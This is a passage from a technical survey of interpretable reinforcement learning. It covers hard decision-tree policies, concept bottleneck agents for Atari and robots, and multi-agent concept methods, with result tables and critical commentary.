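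Marton and colleagues measured this loss and proposed a way to avoid it. Their method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree hard throughout training. To decide whether variable x is above threshold τ, it computes

round(1 / (1 + e^−(x − τ)))

which is always 0 or 1. The rounding has no useful slope, so when SYMPOL calculates how to change τ, it leaves out the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve inside it. With x = 0.4 and τ = 0.5, the curve gives 0.475, which rounds to 0, but its slope is about 0.25, so training can still tell which way to move the threshold. SYMPOL chooses the variable for each test in a similar way, by giving every variable a score and using only the highest.

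The substitute slope doesn't remove the instability caused by changing a test near the top of the tree. To reduce this instability, SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the starting amount, and averages over larger batches. It also pulls the scores for each test towards zero, so that a test can still switch to another variable late in training.

The table gives average returns on five control tasks, where higher is better. The simplified version of VIPER produces the distilled tree, which imitates the network and has a depth of at most 8.

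| Task | Network | Soft tree | Same tree, hardened | Distilled tree | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging a two-part arm) | −72 | −77 | −205 | −75 | −80 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −124 | −221 | −150 | −57 |
| Mountain car | 95 | −4 | −10 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −310 | −1,343 | −854 | −323 |

Hardening the soft tree ruined its performance on CartPole and Pendulum. Vos and Verwer got a similar result when they tested the differentiable trees of Silva and colleagues on 13 environments, where the hardened trees did no better than random actions. SYMPOL doesn't need a hardening step because it optimises the same tree that people read. It performed almost as well as the network on three of the tasks, but clearly worse on Pendulum. No tree reached the score of 200 that counts as solving lunar lander.

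SYMPOL did better in small grid worlds, where the agent's inputs are categories such as "wall", "lava" and "empty". It matched the network in most of them, and it scored 0.95 against the network's 0.76 in one with a gap in a wall of lava. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the SYMPOL results and likewise concludes that trees are best suited to categorical inputs.

Reading a policy can also reveal a fault, as it did in one grid world where the agent had learned to reach a goal that was always in the same corner. Marton and colleagues read its tree and saw that it followed the wall and avoided lava but never checked for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did the network policies. After they retrained the agent with random positions, its new tree did check for the goal, and the agent solved the changed worlds. A team could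 also have found the fault by moving the goal without reading the tree, but reading it showed Marton and colleagues what to test.

### A proof about mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, approach the cost of trees by proof. Their maze is an open space of d dimensions with k box-shaped obstacles, and the agent pays 1 for each step until it reaches the goal. They prove that some decision tree always finds a shortest route and has a depth of at most the order of

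log k + 2ᵈ

In two dimensions, the proof extends the edges of every obstacle into lines across the maze and draws two more lines through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either entirely free or entirely blocked. Some shortest route always runs from corner to corner of these rectangles, so the agent only has to choose which corner to head for next. The tree finds the agent's column and row by repeatedly halving the possibilities, which takes about log k tests. It then compares up to four corners, adding the agent's distance to each corner to the known distance from that corner to the goal.

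With 10 obstacles, there are up to 21 lines in each direction and 484 rectangles. Finding the column and row takes about ten tests and comparing the corners takes three, so a person could follow any single decision. But with up to four possible corners for each rectangle, the whole tree could have almost 2,000 leaves. Mansour and colleagues define the complexity of a policy as the depth of its tree, and their conclusion that interpretability requires no loss of performance depends on that choice. Their tree's total size is far larger than that of any tree the other papers call readable. The last tests also compare sums of distances instead of single variables. In ten dimensions, the term 2ᵈ alone is 1,024, so even the depth is no longer small.

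Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that Mansour and colleagues call the policy interpretable because it is a tree, without checking whether anyone could interpret it.

### Forty thousand simple policies

Kohler and colleagues tried to measure readability across different kinds of policy. They took trained networks from a public collection and copied them into four simpler forms:

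- linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of the inputs;
- decision trees of five sizes;
- oblique trees of five sizes, whose tests can use weighted sums of several variables;
- neural networks of four sizes, the largest with two layers of 16 units.

They did this for eight classic control tasks, four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and four Atari games in which the agent receives a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen. Repeated runs and different imitation methods produced about 40,000 policies. Around 35,000 of these were for classic control and only 400 for Atari, so there is much less evidence for the hardest tasks.

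The study rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every calculation written out, then used two measurements of the program in place of human readers. The time the program takes to choose one action stands for the effort of following a single decision, and its size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without the rewriting, policies of very different sizes had almost the same measurements.

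The two measures rank policies differently. Trees are more readable than neural networks when measured by time, because each decision uses only one path. A small network can be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size, which fits Lipton's point about deep trees. Both measures are crude. A processor multiplies −30.83 by 0.041 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but most people would find the comparison much easier. The measures also ignore whether the inputs mean anything to the reader.

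Kohler and colleagues then plotted return against each measure. On classic control, simple policies nearly always matched the networks they had copied. On the robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, but some fairly simple policies solved Pong and a running robot called HalfCheetah. The best compromise depended on the task:

- On lunar lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return, and a small neural network gave the best compromise. This fits the failure of every tree that Marton and colleagues tried on the same task.
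- On Pong, a tree gave the best compromise, and the more complex policies did not solve the game at all.
- On Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input variables and 18 actions, no policy of any kind reached the target score.

Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity helped on Pong by keeping the policy from fitting accidental details. The result does not show that complexity itself does harm, because their most complex policies were small networks trained with default settings to copy a much larger one. They also used their own judgement to lower some of the targets for solving a task.

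The number of input variables was the best predictor of how long a good policy took to choose an action. In a model that Kohler and colleagues fitted to their results, the number of inputs accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for this time and 36% for the policy's size.

### Where trees fail

None of these experiments gave a tree raw pixels as input. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, and the Atari policies of Kohler and colleagues received lists of objects, so in both cases something other than the tree had already interpreted the image.

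In continuous control, an ordinary decision tree can only approximate a smoothly varying force in steps, because each leaf holds a single fixed action. Suppose a motor's force should equal an input that ranges from −1 to 1, with an error of at most 0.05. Each leaf can then cover a range of 0.1, so the tree needs 20 leaves. If a single tree controls six motors, each with its own input, it needs 20⁶ leaves, or 64 million. Real tasks are less extreme, but Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes for HalfCheetah, and the tree's return was still 4% below the network's (4,014 against 4,189). A linear policy may be a more suitable readable format for smooth control. For the same robot, it has 17 inputs and 6 outputs, or about 108 numbers, and Kohler and colleagues cite work in which linear policies solved MuJoCo tasks.

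A rule such as "push right if angle plus speed is above zero" has a diagonal boundary, which an ordinary tree can only approximate with a series of single-variable tests. An oblique tree can represent the rule in one test, but the reader then has to interpret a weighted sum at every node. Using several agents makes the problem harder, because each agent's tree has to suit the behaviour of the others. *MAVIPER* (2022) addresses this by extending VIPER to teams.

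### How large a tree people can read

These papers set very different limits on tree size. Vos and Verwer allow 8 leaves in their first paper and 16 in most of their second. Marton and colleagues describe SYMPOL's trees as small and interpretable at about 50 nodes on average, or roughly 25 leaves. These limits are based on judgement rather than measurement. Vos and Verwer acknowledge that the right limit is debatable, and Roth and colleagues explicitly assume that people find smaller trees easier to interpret.

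Roth and colleagues base their assumption partly on Donald Michie's report from the 1980s that chess experts struggled to understand a program even though a complex decision tree explained it completely. They also cite psychological research in which people preferred simpler explanations when other things were equal. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies that found trees easier to understand than models built from equations, and another source for the view that people judge models of the same kind differently depending on their size. This evidence suggests that smaller trees are easier to understand, but it doesn't show how many leaves a tree can have before people struggle with it. The experiment by Silva and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it used only one small tree.

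The number may also depend on how the tree is organised. SYMPOL's tree for mountain car has one main rule, to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, and most of its other tests only adjust how hard to push. The swing-up tree of Vos and Verwer first tests the cart's position. If the cart is far to the left, the tree moves it right unless the cart is already moving left and the pole is falling left. The branch for the far right is a mirror image, so a reader can learn both as one rule. Vos and Verwer did not try to summarise the middle branch, where most of the balancing happens.

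## Single agents that act through concepts

An agent that sees only the screen has to work out for itself the positions and speeds that VIPER's Pong tree received ready-made. In a *concept bottleneck policy*, the encoder g turns the state s, usually one or more images, into concept values, and the head f turns those values into an action a:

a = f(g(s))

In Pong, g might output that the ball is 12 pixels above the paddle, and f would then output "up". People can read only the concepts if the head f is a small neural network, but if it is a decision tree, they can also read the rule that maps concepts to actions.

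### What changes when the model acts

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so the states its encoder has to interpret change during training. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. An untrained agent seldom gets through the door, so an encoder trained only on its early attempts gets few examples of open doors. As the agent improves, open doors become common and the encoder has to recognise them. One solution is to label every state the agent encounters during training, but Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) found in *LICORICE* that an earlier method of this kind used between 1 and 15 million labels per task.

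Concept errors also affect later steps. Suppose the encoder classifies a closed door as open, and the agent walks into it. The image doesn't change, so the encoder makes the same mistake at the next step, and the agent may stay there until the episode ends. If the error instead occurred at random on 10% of steps, the agent would lose about 0.1 steps at the door on average. Concept accuracy alone does not distinguish these two kinds of error.

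Missing concepts cause a related problem, because the agent has to treat all states with the same concept values alike. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, apply an existing theorem to limit the loss. Let ε be the largest difference in the Q-value of any action between two states that share all their concept values. The return lost by the best policy based on those concepts is then at most

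2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200. An agent that earns between 0 and 1 per step can't have a return above 100, so the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below 0.005. Raman and colleagues also prove that no choice of concepts is safe against the worst possible encoder errors, because even a nearly perfect encoder could confuse the two states whose values differ most.

### SCoBots: from objects to actions

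Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari agents with several bottlenecks in a row, which they call SCoBots. The agents choose an action in four stages:

1. An object extractor lists what is on the screen, such as the ball and the two paddles in Pong.
2. Each object gets a set of properties, including its current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
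3. Fixed functions written by people compute relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
4. An action rule chooses a move from the relations and, if needed, the properties. A small neural network learns this rule from rewards, and VIPER then converts it into a decision tree.

In the skiing game, for example, one path through the tree leads to "right" because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. Relations like this distance matter because an ordinary tree cannot subtract one position from another. Removing them lowered the tree agents' scores in six of nine games, but lowered the neural network versions' scores in only one.

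The table gives average game scores. For the "guided" agents, the researchers removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards computed from the concepts. The deep agents are neural networks that take the screen image as input. The main comparison uses a newer version of the games, which sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random.

| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Deep agent | Deep agent, older version | Human |
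|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 100 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 |
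| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.3 |

The unguided SCoBots matched or beat the deep agents in every game except Freeway, where they were 0.8 points behind. But the deep agents had to learn to interpret the screen, while the SCoBots received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory. The scores therefore show that named objects and relations are enough to play these games about as well as the deep agents did, but not that the SCoBots would have scored as well if they had to detect those objects on the screen. The deep agents are also an unstable baseline, since their Kangaroo score was 17 times as high in the older version, which also used different training settings.

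Delfosse and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by hiding 5% of objects and adding random errors of about three pixels to the positions. This noticeably affected only Kangaroo. They ran this test on the neural network versions but not on the trees, whose sharp thresholds may be more sensitive to such errors.

### The shortcut in Pong

When Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of an unguided Pong agent, they found that it relied on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. The two heights had a correlation of 99.6% over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide to the ball's position.

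The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and both the SCoBots and the deep agents dropped to the level of random play. The deep agents' saliency maps had not revealed a problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected from an agent that plays properly. The SCoBot's tree shows the shortcut directly, but the drop alone doesn't prove that the deep agents used the same one, because hiding the opponent also gives a network an unfamiliar picture.

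To repair the agent, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, so that no rule could refer to it. The agent trained on the shortened list scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. This edit changes what the policy can learn, whereas correcting a bird's wing colour changes a single decision. Someone could also hide the opponent from a deep agent during training, but would first need a reason to suspect that the opponent was the problem.

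Named concepts also make it easy to write extra rewards, though these can still produce unintended behaviour. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Unguided SCoBots and deep agents scored well without finishing the level, while SCoBots with an added reward for moving towards the joey completed it. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the skier for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. It skied down the slope only after they added a reward for speed.

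### LICORICE: learning concepts from few labels

SCoBots avoid the labelling problem by taking objects from the game's memory. Ye and colleagues instead train an encoder on images and try to label as few of them as possible. Their method, LICORICE, divides a fixed budget of labels over several rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and keep only a random 2% or 10% of the states it visits, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Continue until there are 4 to 10 times as many states as the round can label.
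2. Train five separate concept models on the labels collected so far.
3. Label the states on which the five models disagree most, retraining them after each batch until the round's budget runs out.
4. Train the encoder on all the labels, then freeze it.
5. Train the head on rewards, using the frozen encoder's concept values.

For concepts with a fixed list of values, disagreement is 1 minus the share of models that output the most common value. If three models output "open" for a door and two output "closed", the disagreement is 0.4.

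In the results below, each label covers all the concepts in one state, so 300 labels in DoorKey contain 3,600 concept values. Returns are percentages of the return an agent reached when given the true concepts. In Pong, 0% corresponds to a random player's score of −21. The "best alternative" is the best of three simpler ways to use the same label budget.

| Task | Labels | LICORICE | Best alternative | LICORICE with GPT-4o labels |
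|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 500 | 100% | 36% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 89% | 83% |
| Moving obstacles | 300 | 99% | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 96% | 22% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 98% | 13% |

LICORICE reached about the same return as the earlier method with thousands of times fewer labels. Collecting labels over several rounds mattered most in CartPole, where using the whole label budget in one round reduced the return to 53%. This supports the view that an encoder needs labels from states that a better policy visits. In CartPole and Pong, the agents with true concepts also reached the highest possible scores, 500 and 21, so the bottleneck did not lower performance there. For the other tasks, the comparison does not show what an unrestricted network would achieve. The labels for the "LICORICE" and "Best alternative" columns came from the simulators or game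 memory, not from people, who would make mistakes.

The last column gives the results when GPT-4o, a vision-language model released in 2024, labelled the images. In CartPole, it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well but not their speeds, which it had to infer from several frames. In Boxing, it had to give coordinates on a 160-by-210-pixel screen, and about 80% of them were off by more than five pixels. Even in DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open. More labels did not always help. In Boxing, the return fell from 34% to 22% as the number of labels grew from 1,000 to 3,000.

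An agent can earn a high return with inaccurate concepts. In Pong, LICORICE reached 99% of the maximum return with 1,000 labels, although 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these errors may be tiny, because a concept can have hundreds of possible values and only an exact match counts as correct. The head also learns from the encoder's values as they are, so it can adapt to consistent mistakes that could mislead a person reading the values. Raising the budget to 5,000 labels cut the concept error to 24% but hardly changed the return, so the extra labels mainly benefited the human reader.

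Ye and colleagues also tested corrections by adding errors to the concept values and then replacing those values with the true ones, one concept at a time. The errors greatly reduced the return, and the corrections raised it again. In one DoorKey example, correcting a single concept, whether the door was open, changed the agent's action. However, correcting an agent throughout an episode would require someone to check its concepts at every step, which is far more work than checking them for one photograph.

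### Choosing concepts that matter for decisions

LICORICE works with concepts that someone has already chosen. Raman and colleagues automate part of this choice. Given a long list of yes/no concepts and the Q-values of a trained policy, their method selects a limited number of concepts that together separate the states whose Q-values differ most. A concept's usefulness therefore depends on what can happen later. For instance, the door's location matters only if the agent can get the key.

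The researchers let each agent use a quarter of the available concepts and compared their method with three simpler ones, including random choice. With perfect concept values, their method did best in four of five environments. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, its reward was 44% higher than the best alternative's, but it did poorly in Pong. When encoders predicted the concepts with errors, either this method or a variant that allows for errors was best or close to best in all four environments tested.

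In the MiniGrid task, which also involves a key and a door, more accurate concepts made the agent learn faster, while more concepts raised the highest reward it could reach. In CartPole, two concepts limited the reward to 38 out of 100 however accurate they were, while three concepts with 95% accuracy allowed 77. For Pong, even 95% accuracy was not enough for a near-optimal reward. LICORICE succeeded with mostly wrong values, but its accuracy figure measures something different. An error of one pixel in the ball's position may be harmless, whereas a wrong answer to "Is the ball above the paddle?" can send the agent the wrong way.

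### Robots, Go and driving

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to real robots that store groceries, heat bread, pour cola and brew coffee. A language model lists concepts for each task, such as whether an object is inside a container. GPT-5.1 answers a yes/no question about every concept in each training image. These answers are used to train a small concept layer, so the robot doesn't need GPT-5.1 when it runs. A decision tree uses the concept values, and those from the previous step if needed, to choose the next skill. Separate controllers carry out the movements, which the tree doesn't explain.

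Wen and colleagues report that their agent has higher completion rates overall than earlier concept models with linear heads, especially on the harder tasks. They compared it with only one opaque model, a vision-language model that chose skills from the task description, so it is unclear how well an opaque network trained on the same demonstrations would have done. The concept layer also trains partly on the correct skill, and the tree applies thresholds to soft concept values. The same combination allowed one coin's value to hide the result of another, so a tree that looks readable could rely on information hidden in this way.

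*Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent whose concept bottleneck caused no measurable loss of performance. However, the agent beat GNU Go in every game, so GNU Go is too weak an opponent to reveal a small loss. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves with random ones wherever a concept labelled C16 was active, its win rate fell to 51.8%. Doing the same for C47, which was active twice as often, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. The test shows which positions matter most, but a person still has to work out what C16 means.

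Other tasks also lack a ready-made vocabulary of concepts. Delfosse and colleagues point to Ms. Pac-Man, where the distance to a ghost is not very informative if a wall is in the way, and suggest adding methods that find paths through the maze. Ye and colleagues say that driving data does not come with concept labels. They add that the choice of concepts can strongly affect performance for reasons that are often unclear.

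Two recent papers on driving look for concepts inside trained networks instead. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) breaks a driving model's internal values into sparse concepts and reports that changing those linked to errors improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that predictably alter a planner's output. Its planner had an average position error of 1.40 metres, slightly lower than the 1.48 to 1.50 metres of three competitors. That planner does not have to plan through named concepts, so its accuracy does not show how a concept bottleneck would affect a driving model's performance.

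## Teams of agents

An agent in a team usually sees only part of the world, a condition called *partial observability*. A defender may not see an attacker that its teammate sees, and it rarely knows what the teammate will do next. Each agent still has to choose an action from its own observation, so the team has one policy per agent.

Agents can often share more information during training than afterwards. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the training algorithm uses every agent's observations and actions, but each trained agent acts on its own observations alone. QMIX, a common baseline, works this way. Each agent has a network that estimates the value Qᵢ of each of its own actions, and a single *mixer* network combines the agents' values into one estimate for the team. Raising one agent's value never lowers the team's estimate, so when each agent picks its own highest-valued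 action, they form the joint action that the mixer rates highest. The agents therefore don't need the mixer after training. A simpler method, VDN, adds the agents' values together.

### Why teams are harder to read

A single decision tree could control a whole team if each leaf held a joint action, one action for every agent. Four agents with five actions each have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions. A tree of depth 9 has at most 512 leaves, so a tree with a leaf for every joint action needs a depth of at least 10. Ten such agents have almost 9.8 million joint actions, which require a depth of at least 24. A good policy may use only a few joint actions, but the tree would also have to test what all the agents see, so no agent could follow it using only its own observations.

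With separate trees, each agent's tree needs only five leaves to cover its own actions. But a person who understands every tree may still not know what the team will do. Suppose two defenders have to guard two targets, and each follows the rule "go to the nearer target". If both start on the left, both go left and the right target is unguarded. Neither rule looks wrong on its own, so a reader can find the fault only by working through both for the same situation.

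The concepts are also harder to predict. In a game of tag, which attacker a defender should chase depends on whom its teammates are chasing, and the defender may not be able to see that.

Teammates also change while an agent learns. Suppose two agents earn a point if they choose the same door. While the teammate goes left 80% of the time, going left is worth 0.8 points on average. If the teammate's next update lowers that rate to 30%, going left is worth only 0.3 points, although the task is the same. Pooled training helps because a value estimate can take the teammate's action as an input, and the value of matching that action stays at 1 however often the teammate goes left.

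Finally, the chance that at least one agent is wrong rises with the size of the team. If each agent misjudges an important concept on 5% of steps, independently of the others, at least one agent is wrong on 19% of steps in a team of four and on 40% in a team of ten. The mistaken agent may then not be where its teammates planned for it to be.

### Growing trees together

VIPER trains a tree to imitate a network, and *MAVIPER* presents two ways to extend it to several agents. The simpler one, IVIPER, trains one tree at a time while expert networks control all the other agents. Each tree therefore learns to play beside experts, although it will later play beside other small trees that make mistakes. The paper recommends this method when only one agent has to be readable or when the agents don't need to coordinate.

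The second algorithm, MAVIPER, prepares the trees for each other. The current trees control the whole team while it collects new states, and it weights each state x for agent i by

wᵢ(x) = average over the others' actions of [Qᵢ(x, expert's action, others' actions) − minₐ Qᵢ(x, a, others' actions)]

Suppose a defender's worst action loses it 10 points if its teammate covers the other target and 2 points if not. If the two cases are equally likely, the weight is 6. IVIPER would calculate the weight as if the teammate acts like the expert and covers the other target, which gives 10.

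MAVIPER also grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before it adds a level to one agent's tree, it predicts which action each agent's finished tree would choose in every training state. It drops the states in which too few agents would choose correctly. If a manoeuvre needs two agents and one agent's tree is too small to learn its part, this filter keeps the other agent's tree from using leaves on that manoeuvre. The filter could also do harm, because an agent may need to learn from states in which its teammate makes a mistake.

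The experiments used three small simulated worlds and trees with a depth of at most 6, which allows up to 64 leaves. In one world, two defenders guard two targets from an adversary that doesn't know which target is real, and the defenders succeed if they cover both at once. The expert networks were trained with MADDPG, which pools information during training. IVIPER and MAVIPER generally did better than two simpler ways of training trees, and MAVIPER's agents coordinated better than IVIPER's. The simpler methods also produce trees, so these comparisons don't measure how much return a team loses by using trees instead of neural networks.

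The trees test features of each agent's own observation, and one tree of depth 2 shows an agent heading for a landmark. Networks supply the Q-values for training, but nothing combines the agents' choices after training. A reader can therefore follow each agent's whole policy from its tree, but not how the policies interact.

MIXRTs (Zichuan Liu and colleagues, 2025) mixes the outputs of *recurrent* soft decision trees, which carry information from one step to the next so that an agent can use what it saw earlier. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), Sun, Sun and colleagues place MIXRTs among methods that explain decisions through their intermediate weights. They argue that differentiable trees may be hard to keep readable when coordination is complicated. This is plausible, since soft trees are hard to read even with only one agent, but the nine methods they compared did not include MIXRTs.

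### Testing for teamwork by disabling concepts

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) gives every agent its own concept bottleneck policy. An agent sees a window of 5 by 5 grid cells, along with its own position and orientation. Its concepts also cover its teammates. In a cooking game, they include where each cook is, which way it faces and whether it is carrying a tomato, a dish or soup. Grupen chose the concepts, and the simulator supplied their true values during training. The agents have no memory, so a cook can only guess the position of a teammate that is out of view.

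The agents train separately with PPO, a policy gradient method, and have no mixer. λ weights the concept loss, as in joint training.

Grupen then uses interventions to study the team instead of correcting it. He fixes a concept at an uninformative value, such as 0, and measures

average return with the agent's own estimate − average return with the fixed value

If two cooks coordinate by watching each other, disabling their concepts about each other should lower the return. Grupen disabled these concepts in a kitchen where each side had its own ingredients and pots. The return collapsed for pairs that divided the work, with one cook fetching tomatoes and the other carrying dishes, but didn't fall for a pair that cooked separately on opposite sides. In a kitchen where an impassable counter forced the cooks to pass items across, the return fell almost to zero for every pair. Disabling agents'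 concepts about themselves also revealed which agents were idle, because disabling theirs didn't change the team's return.

The test can miss some kinds of teamwork. In another of Grupen's experiments, three pursuers learned to chase an evader without seeing each other. They settled into fixed roles, each approaching from its own side. This let them catch evaders slightly faster than themselves, while pursuers that ran straight at the evader could not. Disabling information about teammates would have had no effect on them because they never had any. A drop in return is good evidence that agents use information about each other, but the absence of a drop does not show that they act independently.

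When Grupen disabled the cooks' concepts one at a time, only the teammate's orientation mattered. This was unexpected because a cook would seem to need the teammate's position too. He repeated the test with orientation values that the agents had often produced, and the return still fell, so unfamiliar inputs had not caused the drop. When he trained new cooks without the orientation concept, they relied on whether the teammate was carrying soup. He concludes that such teams depend on narrow conventions, which may explain why they often fail with unfamiliar partners.

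Another possibility is that the orientation value contained leaked information about the teammate. Grupen tested for leakage in agents from a different game, Clean Up, by replacing all their estimates with the true values, which lowered the return only slightly. In the kitchen, he trained a version whose encoder learned only from the concept labels, and it earned about the same return. That makes it less likely that the cooks needed leakage to do well, but it doesn't show what the orientation value contained.

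Clean Up also shows how one agent's error can affect another. The agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a river. When Grupen disabled concepts, the returns of agents 1 and 2 changed together, as if the two were coordinating. To check this, he recorded every agent's return under each intervention and used a sparse regression to link interventions that had similar results.

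The regression found no link between agents 1 and 2, but it linked two of agent 1's concepts, the nearest pollution and the orientation of agent 4. Recordings of the game showed why these were linked. Agent 4 cleaned the river, and agent 1 used agent 4's movements to decide when to go and eat the new apples. When either concept was disabled, agent 1 collided with agent 2, so the error harmed an agent that had no part in the disrupted behaviour. The regression alone could not have shown the collision, because a link means only that two interventions had similar results.

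In a two-against-two game of capture the flag, Grupen used the same kind of test to identify the agents' roles. One red agent's return depended on its concepts about itself, the blue attacker and its own flag, which suggested it was a defender. The other red agent's return depended on its concepts about both flags and every agent, which suggested it was an attacker. Recordings of the game confirmed both roles.

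With λ at 0.5 or below, the concept policies matched ordinary PPO in all the environments. Performance fell when λ was above 0.75, and at 5 or more the agents earned no reward in all but the easiest environment, because the concept loss dominated training. Grupen's baseline had the same layers as the concept policy, including the narrow one, and lacked only the concept loss. The result therefore shows that, at low λ, tying the narrow layer's values to named concepts had little effect on performance, but a network without that layer might have done better.

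### Missing concepts and residuals

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the concept list leaves something out. In their game of tag, defenders try to keep an equal number of attackers from reaching a goal. The attackers follow scripted strategies, and all the defenders share one policy, which learns from pooled experience but runs separately for each defender. Experts chose five concepts:

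- whether an opponent is close enough to tag;
- the attacking team's strategy (left, right or random);
- which attacker to pursue;
- the relative direction of each attacker;
- the distance to each attacker.

The researchers trained a "hard" model without a residual and a "soft" model with one. The names refer to the residual, not to whether the concept values are yes/no or graded. The soft model also had only the first three concepts. The table shows how often the defenders won in simulation. The baseline is MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, without concepts.

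| Defenders against attackers | No concepts | Five concepts, no residual | Three concepts, no residual | Three concepts and a residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 23% | 51% |
| 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 27% | 55% |
| 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | – | 32% |

The most interpretable model won most often, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. That trade-off appears only when concepts are missing. With three concepts, adding the residual raised the win rate by 28 points in both of the smaller games, but it also sent 23 or 52 unnamed values to the head alongside 9 or 12 concept values. Training was still unreliable, with a standard deviation of 35 points between runs in the two-against-two game. The researchers did not combine all five concepts with a residual, so it is unclear whether a residual would still help when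 the list is nearly complete.

The large lead over MAPPO is weaker evidence than it seems, because the baseline did not receive the concept labels and settled on a poor strategy of driving in circles while constantly trying to tag. A fairer baseline would have predicted the concepts as a side task. The game also involves little partial observability, because every defender receives the positions, speeds and orientations of all the agents. Each defender mainly has to work out the attackers' strategy and whom to chase.

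To keep the residual from repeating the concepts, the researchers partly removed the correlation between the two. But correlation measures only linear relationships. For example, if a concept is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its square is uncorrelated with the concept but still reveals whether the concept is 0.

Corrections made the biggest difference when the team moved from simulation to games with four small robots, two on each side. The real robots moved differently, and the concept estimates became much worse. The hard model won 25% of 20 games on its own and 95% when a program corrected every wrong concept at every step. The soft model had no direction or distance concepts to correct, and its win rate went from 10% to 0% with corrections, a difference of only two games. In simulation, where the concepts were already fairly accurate, corrections did not significantly help any model.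 So the hard model's head still worked on the robots, but no person could correct several agents many times a second.

In a further test, the team won less often when the researchers forced both defenders to pursue the same attacker. Each defender's choice could look reasonable by itself, so a supervisor would have to compare concepts across agents to notice the mistake.

### Unlabelled concepts and a shared context

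In ELV, a method by Sun and colleagues, agents learn their concepts without labels. A recurrent network summarises what an agent has seen and done, and produces 16 concepts, each a concept embedding with a "true" and a "false" vector. ELV trains the concepts to contain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation. During training, it also compresses all the agents' concepts into a shared context vector of 32 numbers, from which another network has to reconstruct the full state of the game.

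The context determines how much each concept counts towards the value of an action:

Qᵢ = w · Σₖ (αₖ + βₖ)cₖ + b

Here cₖ is the vector for concept k. The weight αₖ measures how well the concept fits the shared context, and βₖ depends on how the concept combines with the other agents' concepts. During training, QMIX's mixer combines the values Qᵢ as usual.

Sun and colleagues name the concepts only after training. They measure how strongly each part of the reconstructed observation responds to each concept, then match every part to one concept, even if none fits well. On a map from the game StarCraft II where three units fight five, 11 of the 16 concepts received labels, such as "Enemy unit 1 tracking" and "Self-state". These labels only name groups of inputs, so a reader can't tell from them whether a concept represents an enemy's distance, its health or the danger it poses. One recorded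 game provides some evidence for the enemy label, as the concept's activation fell when the enemy moved away, rose when it came back and dropped sharply when it died.

The researchers also fixed each labelled concept at "false" or "true" for ten games. The unmodified team won all ten. It won none when the concept for an agent's own state or for the third enemy was fixed at "false", but still won eight or nine when either concept about a teammate was fixed. Disabling one concept doesn't remove all information about teammates, which also enters through the shared context and the weights βₖ. Grupen's test, which would suggest that these agents coordinate very little, may therefore be misleading here.

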